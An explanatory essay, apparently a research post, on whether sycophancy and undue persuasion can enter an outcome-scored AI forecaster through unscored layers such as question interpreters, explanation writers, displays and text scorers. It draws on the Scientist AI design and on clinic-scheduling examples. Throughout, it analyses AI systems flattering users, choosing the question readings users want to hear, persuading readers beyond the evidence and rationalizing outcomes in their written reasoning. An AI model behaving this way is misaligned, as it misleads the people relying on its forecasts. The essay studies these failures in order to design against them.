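# Explanations and question wording around a calibrated AI predictor: testing for sycophancy and persuasion

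## What it means to score a predictor on outcomes

An AI predictor is a model that takes a statement about the world and returns a probability that the statement is true. For example, given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. That statement comes from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, which describes one design built around such a predictor. Developers can score a predictor's probabilities against what happens and train it to score well. This approach is appealing because the score doesn't depend on whether an answer pleases the person who asks, whereas ordinary chat assistants tend to agree with their users.

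Users rarely see the predicted probability alone, though. Other software turns their question into a statement precise enough to forecast, writes an explanation of the answer, and displays the two together. Developers usually tune that software on human ratings. Sycophancy and undue influence on users' beliefs could therefore return through this software, which is never scored on outcomes.

AI forecasters are already good enough for this to matter. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time in September 2026. In another contest that summer, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The Hindustan Times article adds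 that these systems can explain their reasoning, which helps persuade decision-makers to take the forecasts seriously.

### Forecasts, outcomes and calibration

A probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1 attached to a statement that may turn out true or false. A resolved outcome is the later, agreed fact of whether the statement was true, written y = 1 if it was and y = 0 if it was not. Even a simple outcome like rain takes some work to agree on because, as Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, a rain forecast depends on choices about how much rain counts and over what area.

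A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. Calibration is therefore measured over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities. Höltgen uses a more general definition, in which forecasts are calibrated on a set of events when the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Someone with such forecasts can work out how many of the events will happen, but not which ones. Calibration also depends on the set of questions. A predictor can be calibrated over everything its users ask and still give probabilities ten points too high on new medicines, if its probabilities on other questions are correspondingly too low.

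It is also easy to be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on half of all days in a town, a forecaster who announces 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for planning. Suppose a second forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on half the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. This forecaster is also calibrated, and the forecasts help separate wet days from dry ones. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) calls this ability resolution and notes that a forecaster can have it without calibration. Someone who always reports the reverse of the truth is badly calibrated, but a listener who knew the habit could learn a great deal from the reports.

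*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), an analysis of Italian league football, found that a forecast of the base rate (the overall frequency of home wins) was almost perfectly calibrated but hardly distinguished one match from another. The betting market's closing price and a statistical model were about equally well calibrated, but the market scored better because its probabilities were sharper, meaning further from middling values. A claim that a predictor is calibrated therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of how well it distinguishes between cases.

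### Scores that reward an honest report

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a single penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. The Brier score is (p − y)², the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, so lower is better.

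Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster knows it. Reporting 0.7 costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9, perhaps to sound more decisive, costs 0.01 on a wet day and 0.81 on a dry one, and the average rises to 0.25. In general, if the true chance is q, the average cost of reporting p is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No report can change the first term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second is zero only when p equals q.

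The log score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It too has its lowest average at p = q, but it penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that total certainty in the wrong answer brings an infinite penalty. Scoring rules like these, which give the best expected score for reporting one's true belief, are called proper scoring rules. The plain distance between p and y looks like a sensible penalty but is not proper, as the last column shows.

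| Report, when the true chance is 0.7 | Average Brier score | Average log score | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 1. A developer who chose that penalty would train the predictor to be overconfident while believing that scoring on outcomes made it report its actual beliefs.

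Proper scores also give a larger penalty to the forecaster who always announces 50% (0.25 a day) than to the one who alternates between 90% and 10% (0.09 a day). In Waghmare and Ziegel's general formula, the expected score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (the power to tell cases apart), plus the uncertainty of the events. For the better forecaster in the rainy town, this is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09.

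The guarantee holds only on average, and on any one wet day the forecaster who exaggerated to 0.9 beats the honest one. In the long run their scores differ by only 0.04 a question, and it takes about eighty resolved questions to distinguish that gap from luck at two standard errors. The guarantee also covers only which report scores best, and training may not teach a model to give that report. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket, with the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², as the reward. Although the Brier score is proper, one common training algorithm, which rescales the rewards within each question, pushed 39% of the forecasts into the top or bottom tenth of the scale, many of them to exactly 0 or 1.

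With a different algorithm, more questions and an average over seven runs, the model reached a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 new questions, compared with 0.215 for its starting version and 0.151 for market prices. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The choice of proper scoring rule also matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five as training rewards. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the model trained on the log score had the lowest calibration error.

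### Training on approval

Most of the text that people read from AI systems comes from a different process, approval training, which means changing or selecting a model by human ratings or preferences, or by a learned imitation of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formally describes the usual version, in which raters pick the answer they prefer from two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number r, so that differences in r predict the raters' choices. In the standard form, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A's reward is one point higher, raters should choose it about 73% of the time.

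Finally, developers tune the original model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. In the ideal case, the tuned model's probability of giving an answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly the tuning favours reward. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. The tuned model gives the favoured answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, so a modest preference among raters can lead the model to give the same answer nearly every time. Developers can get a similar effect without further training by drawing several answers and showing users the one with the highest reward.

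Approval training doesn't use the outcome y. Truth affects the rating only to the extent that raters can recognise it and prefer it. They often can when checking arithmetic, but not when judging a forecast about 2040. Raters also sometimes reward text that misleads them. Raising a calibrated forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 to please a hopeful user worsens the Brier score by 0.04 on average, however grateful the user is. Under approval training, the same change may earn a higher rating long before the outcome is known.

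### Sycophancy and persuasion

Two failures could follow, and each needs its own test. Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards what the user believes or hopes, without evidence that warrants the shift. Persuasion, in the narrow sense used here, is moving a reader's belief further than the predictor's probabilities support, or away from those probabilities.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried out a commercial AI forecaster with a question about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. In a hypothetical case based on that question, a predictor gives the project a 7% chance of halving infections by 2040. One user mentions having just donated to the project, and reads an explanation that dwells on promising research and calls success "a real possibility". Another user calls the project hype and reads that it is "a long shot".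 Both users see the same 7%, but the wording is sycophantic because it follows each user's opinion.

A user with no opinion might read four paragraphs of accurate facts about viral mutation and failed vaccines and come away convinced that the chance is below 1%. The explanation persuaded this user without flattering them, by moving their estimate well below the number it was supposed to explain.

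The phrase "without evidence that warrants it" is an important part of the definition of sycophancy. A donor's enthusiasm is hardly evidence about viruses, but an unpublished trial result would be, and an answer that ignored it would be worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work that similarly treats sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than rational inference allows.

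Sycophancy can also come from sources other than approval training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from raw "base" models, which have only learned to continue text, to released assistants. They put multiple-choice questions to each version with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted its answers towards the claim, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping a stated answer merely because the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training. An explanation writer trained without human ratings may therefore still inherit some deference from its base model.

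Persuasion has a broader ordinary meaning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour as persuasion, and treats manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, as the harmful part of it. By that standard, a reader who moves from 30% to 7% on seeing the forecast has been persuaded. The narrower sense excludes this case, because the system is meant to move readers to 7%, but it includes readers who move too far because of facts that look sound. An explanation writer's job is to supply information, so that risk is considerable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, apparently because they could supply more information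 faster.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran an experiment with 616 people, most of whom talked aloud with a language model for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When the researchers told the model to hold one position, people's opinions moved towards it. Sycophantic softening and validation appeared in nearly every conversation and affected how people experienced it, but had no association with how far their opinions moved. The experiment covered only one model and one topic, and there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison, so this null result is weaker than it sounds. It does suggest that a system could pass a test for flattery and still change its readers' opinions. Checking the text for manipulative cues may not reveal whether it persuades people either, since Akbulut and colleagues found that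 the frequency of such cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

### From a user's words to a displayed answer

The question about colds passes through five stages. It starts as the user's words, "Will that new project actually get rid of colds?" No outcome could settle this, because "get rid of" has no threshold and the question has no date. A component called the interpreter therefore rewrites it as an exact statement, perhaps "By the end of 2040, the yearly rate of respiratory infections in the United States will be at most half the 2025 rate." Another interpreter might have used total eradication, or 2060, which would have changed the probability.

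The predictor takes the exact statement and returns a probability of 0.07. An explanation writer then writes prose to accompany the number, choosing which reasons to mention and how strongly to state them. Finally, the display might show "7%" in large type above the explanation, or the word "unlikely" with the figure one click away.

In 2040, someone can look up the infection rates and compute the penalty, (0.07 − y)². This penalty scores only the probability. It would be the same if the interpreter had picked the statement to suit the user's hopes, or if the explanation had left every reader believing the probability was 40%. The interpreter, the explanation writer and the display are unscored layers, meaning that they shape what the user reads but are not scored against outcomes. Even the user's words depend partly on the system, which may suggest questions or invite a follow-up. This leaves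 open what, if not outcomes, shapes the user's words, the exact statement, the explanation and the display.

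## Listing the layers and the signal that shapes each

A builder can make a table with a row for each component of the system. Each row records what the component takes in, what trained it, who chooses between its versions, and whether any later outcome could count against it. In the colds example, infection rates in 2040 can count against the predictor, but no infection rate could show that the explanation writer was wrong to call success "a real possibility".

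Each row should cover one job rather than one model. If the same language model rewrites the question and writes the explanation, it needs two rows, since developers may have tuned the two prompts differently. Components that contain no AI need rows too. For example, a rule that replaces any probability below 10% with the word "unlikely" isn't trained, but someone may have kept it because users complained less.

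### How approval gets in

Human approval can influence a component through direct training, selection, shared weights or recycled output. In direct training, the familiar case, developers collect ratings of explanations and tune the component that writes them to earn higher ratings.

Selection can change the explanations without changing the model's weights. A team might write sixteen prompts for the explanation writer, try each on users for a week and keep the one with the best average rating. If flattery and ratings both roughly follow a bell curve across the prompts, with a correlation of 0.5, the winning prompt will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations more flattering than a typical one. A builder who checked only the training records would miss this effect, because those records would contain no ratings.

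If one network produces both the probability and the explanation, they share weights, so tuning the explanation on ratings also changes how the network produces the probability. Ratings can affect the predictor through recycled output too, but this takes longer. Users post explanations online, companies save conversations, and next year's training data includes both. If ratings shaped this year's explanations, next year's predictor learns partly from text that people liked, even though nobody rated the predictor.

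### The parts of Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a good test case because its designers set out to keep approval from shaping the predictor. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), included using Scientist AI to check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action or answer would cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. In the July 2026 version, the design has five main parts.

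Contextualization prepares the training data by turning raw text into statements that are either true or false. It marks each one as a factual observation (such as a measurement or a proven theorem) or as a communication act, which is a record that a named source said something at a certain time. Most text becomes a communication act. For example, when the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records that the Society made the claim, and the Predictor has to work out separately whether it is true. A donor's remark that the colds project is bound to succeed would be recorded the same way. The Predictor is supposed to learn what such remarks are evidence for, rather than learning to produce them as an ordinary language model does.

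The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities you get by starting from a broad set of assumptions and updating on everything in the dataset. Known outcomes are therefore among the facts the Predictor has to account for, and training it doesn't require waiting until 2040 to see what happens.

The Explainer generates intermediate statements relevant to the question, such as whether a broad antiviral drug will reach the market by 2035. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system can average over them to improve its final probability or show them to the user as a trace of the reasoning. The Scaffold is code that calls the Predictor and other tools and selects what to release.

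The Guardrail is a Predictor that estimates whether releasing an answer would make a harmful event more likely. The designers name the event, and the system compares the event's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with the answer released and with it withheld. The Guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, because the log-odds would rise by 0.69. It would release an answer that raised the chance only to 1.2 in 1,000, an increase of 0.18.

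| Part | Takes in | What shapes it | Who or what selects among versions | Could an outcome count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualization | Raw text and data | A list of requirements, with no finished algorithm | Its designers | Only indirectly, through worse predictions |
| Predictor | An exact statement and its context | Distance from the Bayesian posterior | Measures computed on the fixed dataset | Yes, once the outcome is in the dataset |
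| Explainer | The same statement and context | Training alongside the Predictor | The same measures, where it affects the prediction | Only through the final probability |
| Scaffold | The user's request, the Predictor's answers, other tools | Its programmers | Explicit, audited criteria | No |
| Guardrail | A proposed output and a description of the harm | The Predictor's training, plus a threshold | Its designers, for the threshold | Yes for its probabilities, no for the threshold |
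| Explanation writer, if a builder adds one | The probability and the Explainer's statements | The builder's choice, often human ratings | Explicit, audited criteria | No |

The last row isn't one of the five parts, but a builder would probably add a writer because the Explainer produces a list of statements and most users would want prose. The interpreter and the display would also have to be part of the Scaffold, although Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor's uncertainty to reflect any ambiguity in a statement. The design allows the Scaffold to call other AI models, including untrusted ones. A chat model tuned on human ratings could therefore write every word the user reads without breaking any rule about how the Predictor learns.

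The Guardrail would be unlikely to stop an explanation that leaves a hopeful donor believing 40% instead of 7%, because that explanation barely changes the probability of any severe event. Bengio and colleagues describe a Guardrail around a mental-health chatbot, but it guards against severe harm to many initially healthy users. A builder could define the harmful event as "the reader ends up with a false belief", but would then need a Predictor that is good at forecasting what readers will believe.

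### Keeping consequences out of the Predictor's training

Requirement 3.36 in the paper applies to the Predictor's training objective, the rule that updates its weights, and the rule for choosing between saved versions. None of these may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired downstream consequences of deploying its answers".

A thumbs-up is a consequence of deploying an answer, since the user has to see the answer before rating it. For the Predictor, the requirement therefore rules out both training directly on ratings and selecting by ratings. It also rules out choosing between saved versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release. A widely read forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing could start a run that makes the bank fail. A developer who kept the version with the smallest errors might then be favouring forecasts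 that help cause the outcomes they predict. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

The requirement only partly prevents the system's output from returning as training data. Observations made after release can't enter the current training run, but they may join the dataset for a later one as ordinary contextualized records. Contextualization gives some protection, because a blog post that repeats the system's explanation becomes a record that a blogger said so, but that record is still evidence. Suppose a Predictor gave the colds project a 7% chance of success and treated each hopeful post as independent evidence, 1.1 times as likely to appear if the project will succeed as if it will fail. Ten posts would raise its estimate to 16%, and thirty would raise it to 57%. If the Predictor had the information that the bloggers had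 copied the system, the posts would leave its estimate at 7%, but the source, venue and date in each record don't show the copying by themselves.

### Would user satisfaction be an acceptable criterion?

Requirement 5.19 applies outside the Predictor. Every selection step on the Scaffold's side, including deciding whether to release an answer and choosing between candidate outputs, must follow explicit, audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues give examples of acceptable criteria, such as the Predictor's training objective, calibration on the fixed dataset, static evaluation suites, how well a forecast holds up once people have seen it, and the Predictor's estimates of harm.

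These choices can change the probability as well as the prose. Suppose donors watch the forecast for the colds project. If the system publishes 5%, many of them leave and the project's chance of success really is 5%. If it publishes 20%, they stay and the chance really is 20%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the Scaffold has to pick one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also locates this problem in the Scaffold rather than the Predictor, and proposes reporting a set of answers instead of one. A Scaffold that broke such ties by user satisfaction would publish 20% because the donors prefer it, and calibration tests would not detect this, because about 20% of such projects would succeed.

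Satisfaction is easy to turn into an explicit rule, such as showing whichever wording had the highest average rating over the past month. An auditor could confirm that the system followed it. The listed examples rely on fixed data or on the Predictor's own estimates, whereas live ratings depend on how people react to released answers. But the list only gives examples, and a developer could avoid the difference by freezing the ratings. For instance, a set of 2,000 old questions, with answers scored by a reward model trained on last year's ratings, would ordinarily count as a static evaluation suite.

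A satisfaction metric can therefore meet the wording of Requirement 5.19, even though it goes against the design's purpose of keeping the Predictor from telling users what they want to hear. Bengio and colleagues present the requirement as sufficient for their analysis of the Predictor and leave the necessary requirements for scaffolds to future work. As written, the requirement would help an auditor find a satisfaction metric but wouldn't prohibit one.

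It is also unclear how much the requirement would reveal about a trained explanation writer. The training reward may be explicit, but nobody could tell from the formula which phrases the writer learned to use more often. A builder could add a rule that no layer's selection or training criteria may depend on whether users liked an answer. Applying Requirement 3.36 to every layer would go too far, since it would also forbid choosing explanations by whether readers understood them.

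### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's main safety theorem is about the Predictor alone. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the Guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit compared with never answering. The theorem states that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can currently compute either one directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because no training signal points towards those errors.

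Neither argument applies to an explanation writer trained on approval. Flattery requires one habit rather than thousands of coordinated mistakes, and the ratings may reward it directly. Suppose the original model gave a flattering answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model scores that answer two points above the alternatives. Under the idealized formula for approval training, with β = 3, the tuned model would give it 29% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as before.

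Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse, misleading queries, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, and the safety of scaffolds that act as agents. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends adding independent checks on the rest of the system, in a discussion of Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety architecture.

Contextualization is a more basic gap, because everything the Predictor learns passes through it. The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm, and it allows the Predictor's designers to mark some scientific statements as factual. Someone will have to decide whether a published trial result counts as a measurement or as a claim by the trial's sponsors. If the designers decide these cases by asking reviewers which label looks right, human approval will help determine what the Predictor treats as fact.

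### Language models trained on Brier scores

Many forecasters are simpler, with one language model that reads a question, writes out its reasoning and then gives a probability. Turtel and colleagues trained an early example on Polymarket questions. The model has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was given each question with news headlines from before the forecast date. It was trained on the questions in date order and only once each, because repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes. For the final version, the researchers added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

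That version had a Brier score of 0.190, slightly better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. In a simulation with one small bet on each test question, it made $52 on stakes of $433.

The reward for a response depended only on its final number. In one version of the training, the model wrote four responses to a question, and the algorithm compared their rewards after the outcome was known. It then made every word of the better responses more likely and every word of the worse ones less likely. Over many questions, reasoning that leads to better numbers should therefore become more common. A flattering sentence that has no effect on the number will appear about as often in good responses as in bad ones, so the adjustments roughly cancel out. Scoring on outcomes therefore doesn't encourage the model to start flattering, but it also does little to remove any flattery it had already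 learned.

The text can deteriorate in the same way. A change to the algorithm cut the share of extreme forecasts from 39% to 8%, but some of the model's responses began switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence or trailing off into fragments. The reward depended only on the forecast number, which was still usable.

Turtel and colleagues responded by adding an automatic scorer. It penalized gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations, and it could add a bonus for good explanations. This was a sensible repair, but it meant that the final number was no longer the only thing shaping the text. If such a scorer is itself a language model tuned on human ratings, its scores for explanations may reflect what raters liked, and human approval then influences a system that appears to train only on outcomes. That influence also affects the probability, because the same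 weights produce both the probability and the explanation.

| Component | Takes in | What shapes it | Who selects among versions | Could an outcome count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Events of public interest | The people or software that write it | Developers, by filtering | No |
| News search | The question and a date | A commercial search tool | Developers | No |
| Reasoning text | The question and headlines | The Brier reward, plus the text scorer | Developers, mainly by test scores | Only through the final number |
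| Final number | The question, headlines and reasoning | The Brier reward, plus side effects of the text scorer | Developers, by test scores | Yes |
| Text scorer | The whole response | The developers' checklist | Developers | No |
| Summary for users, in a finished product | The reasoning and the number | Often human ratings | The product team, often by ratings | No |

Later systems have changed several of these rows. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included the search for evidence in training. Each evening, the models received 500 questions about the following day, ran at least one web search for each, and gave a probability. The next evening, the system looked up the answers and used the negative Brier score to update the weights. After eight days, three small open models had improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. Training could now penalize a poor choice of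 search terms, but still not a poor choice of questions, because another language model had filtered the questions for being meaningful, safe and possible to settle. About 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer by the next evening, and the researchers dropped them. If events that are slow to be reported differ from the rest, training would miss that difference.

Turtel and colleagues trained on events that were already over, so the model's forecasts could not have affected them. *FutureWorld* trains on forecasts made before the event. The difference hardly matters for a research model whose forecasts nobody acts on, but a popular public forecaster trained this way could earn reward for forecasts that came true because people acted on them. Requirement 3.36 forbids this kind of feedback.

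Other developers have changed the reward. UniPat AI's Echo, described by Han and colleagues, learns from a rubric that grades the forecasting process rather than from outcomes. Its reward therefore depends on whoever writes or applies the rubric, instead of on events as in the other systems. Some researchers use market prices, which are available long before an event is settled. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that combined prices with outcomes. If the market put an event at 60% and it happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counted as correct. This rewards staying close to the crowd, but it isn't approval training, because a price is an opinion about the event and not about the answer.

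### Can users trust the reasoning?

Outcome training gives less assurance than it might appear to about the reasoning a model writes before its number. This is a reason to use a separate explanation writer instead of showing users that reasoning. Lee and colleagues point out that forecasting questions are unusually easy to get right for bad reasons. A model that always answers "no" to questions about dramatic events will earn a good reward on most of them, whatever argument it writes down.

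Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewarding a model on a single outcome may teach it to rationalize outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 10% happens, a response that forecast 80% and confidently explained why has a Brier penalty of 0.04, while a careful response that forecast 10% has a penalty of 0.81. Training on this question makes the confident response more likely. Over ten similar questions, of which one comes true, the careful response does much better, with an average penalty of 0.09 against 0.58. This correction requires similar questions, though, and Lee and colleagues note that some important events, such as presidential elections, are rare and differ greatly from one another.

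Xu and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism that experiments have not established. They suggest rewarding forecasts by comparing them with the frequency of outcomes in similar situations, or limiting which parts of the response the reward can change. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its probabilities with a separate calibrator. That would keep noisy outcomes from shaping the prose, but the displayed number would no longer exactly match the reasoning.

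Even reasoning that reads well may not show what led to the forecast. Xu and colleagues note that a model can reach a conclusion that its earlier steps don't support, and that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting, where nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. For instance, a news article might change the forecast without being mentioned in the written reasoning, so a user who read the reasoning couldn't tell that the article mattered.

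Lee and colleagues propose adding rewards for consistent reasoning, or for correct answers to questions related to the main one. Outcomes can settle the related questions, but a reward for consistency needs a judge. The judge is another component with its own training history, so it would need its own row in the table.

In all these systems the question comes first, and handling it was easier for the researchers than it would be in a public product. Polymarket's questions come with rules for settling them, and *FutureWorld* builds its questions from templates tied to sources that will publish the answer. A user of a public product might ask whether a project will "actually get rid of colds" without giving a date or a way to judge the outcome.

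## Turning a user's words into a question with a definite answer

Suppose the manager of a clinic asks a forecasting product, "Our new scheduling system will cut missed appointments, right?" The message contains a claim and the manager's opinion that it is true. It leaves out how large a cut would count, by when, and whether the new system has to be the cause. The interpreter has to settle these details before the predictor can return a probability.

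### From a message to an exact statement

The interpreter should first separate the claim from the user's opinion of it. Here the claim is that the new system will cut missed appointments, and "right?" shows that the manager expects or hopes for a yes. The interpreter should leave this out of the question but keep anything that helps explain what the manager means. If the message had added that the system pays for itself only when missed appointments fall by 10%, the interpreter should include that in the question.

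The next step is to list the plausible readings. This invented example has three, assuming that the system starts in January 2027.

| Reading | Exact statement | Predictor's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall | The clinic's missed-appointment rate will be lower in 2027 than in 2026. | 0.71 |
| A 10% fall | The rate will be at least 10% lower in 2027 than in 2026. | 0.38 |
| A caused fall | The rate will be at least 10% lower, and the system will have caused a fall of that size. | 0.22 |

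*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) proposes that a good clarification should allow only one answer, which should also be a valid answer to the original question. All three readings meet these criteria, so the criteria can be used to remove vague or irrelevant readings but not to choose among the rest. The paper also points out that a model may recognize only some of the valid readings of a question such as "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has different answers for different films. Similarly, an interpreter that overlooked other causes of a fall, such as a mild winter, would never list the causal reading.

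The interpreter then sets dates, measures and thresholds. It must decide whether a late cancellation counts as a missed appointment, and whether to use a rate or a count, because a clinic that books 20% more appointments could have more missed ones even as the rate falls. It must also specify what "10% lower" means, since a rate of 12% could fall by a tenth, to 10.8%, or by ten percentage points, to 2%.

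Even people who write questions for forecasting sites often leave such gaps. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) gave each question a title, a date and detailed criteria for settling it. They collected over 500 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and only 242 passed their checks, which covered the clarity and precision of the criteria. An interpreter of ordinary messages will need checks at least as strict.

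The causal reading is the hardest to settle, because booking records can't show what would have happened without the system. The clinic could introduce the system at half its sites, chosen at random, and compare the two groups. Without such a comparison, nobody could check the 0.22 against an outcome. An interpreter that accepted only easily settled statements would drop this reading, even though a manager deciding whether to renew the contract may care about it most.

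Finally, the interpreter sends the statements to the predictor, and the product shows the user whichever statement the predictor answered. The manager can notice a misunderstanding in "There is a 38% chance that the missed-appointment rate will be at least 10% lower in 2027 than in 2026" but not in "Probably not." This safeguard works less well when the answer is welcome, because a manager who is pleased with the number has less reason to examine the statement.

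### How calibrated answers can mislead

If developers tune the interpreter on ratings from hopeful users, it will tend to take the question as asking whether the rate will fall at all, because that gives the most welcome answer, 71%. A manager who needs a fall of at least 10% would then see 71% when the relevant probability is 38%. The predictor could still be perfectly calibrated, since among 100 clinics like this one, the rate might fall at 71, fall by at least 10% at 38, and fall by that much because of the system at 22.

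The same interpreter could please someone with the opposite opinion. Suppose a doubtful colleague writes, "The new system won't cut missed appointments, will it?" The interpreter could choose the causal reading and report a 78% chance that the system won't cause missed appointments to fall by at least 10%. The manager reads that success is 71% likely, and the colleague reads that failure is 78% likely. Both forecasts are calibrated, and both people conclude that they are probably right.

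Scoring the interpreter on outcomes wouldn't solve this. Even if all three probabilities are exactly right, the average Brier score is 0.21 for any fall, 0.24 for a 10% fall and 0.17 for a caused fall. An interpreter rewarded for low scores would choose the causal reading here only because its answer is the easiest to predict. It would get an even lower score by choosing a trivial question, such as whether any patient will miss an appointment in 2027.

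### When to average, ask or show every reading

Instead of choosing one reading, the interpreter could weight each by how likely the manager is to have meant it. With weights of 0.2 for any fall, 0.5 for a 10% fall and 0.3 for a caused fall, the average is

0.2 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.22 ≈ 0.40.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gets weights like these by prompting a language model to consider, among other things, how natural each interpretation is and how likely someone would be to intend it.

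The result, 0.40, estimates the chance that whatever the manager meant will come true. Nobody can settle that forecast from the booking records unless the manager later explains which reading was right. The number also doesn't show that the readings differ, since a clear question could get a forecast of 0.40 too.

An interpreter can also win a user's approval by changing the weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average rises to 0.56, although the interpreter has kept every reading and the predictor hasn't changed. Developers could guard against this by asking a sample of managers what they meant before showing them any probabilities, and setting the weights from their replies. If a language model sets the weights instead, developers should give it the claim and its purpose but not the answer the user hopes for.

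Averaging does little harm when the readings have similar probabilities, such as 0.36, 0.38 and 0.41. It may also be necessary when another program needs a single number and no user is available. When the probabilities are far apart, whether to ask the user depends on the decision. If the manager will renew the contract only if success is at least 50% likely, only the any-fall reading supports renewal, so the interpreter should ask which reading the manager means. If the manager requires 80%, no reading is high enough and asking would waste time. The interpreter should ask before showing the probabilities, because otherwise the user may pick the reading whose answer they like best.

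Showing all three readings is better when the user can't reply or hasn't decided what would count as success. The manager could see from 71%, 38% and 22% together that some improvement is likely but that a large one caused by the system isn't. The drawback is length. A message with two ambiguous terms, each with three meanings, has nine readings, so the interpreter would have to select a few that differ enough to matter.

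Language models seldom ask for clarification unless developers make them. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, none newer than 2025, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When just given the questions, the models typically answered over 95% of them. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and they asked less when also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

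Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide ambiguity because human raters reward direct answers, but their experiments didn't test this. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so a product that asked for clarification whenever a model reported ambiguity would annoy its users. Comparing the probabilities for the different readings is a better signal because it shows whether the ambiguity affects the answer.

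### Keeping the user's opinion out of the question

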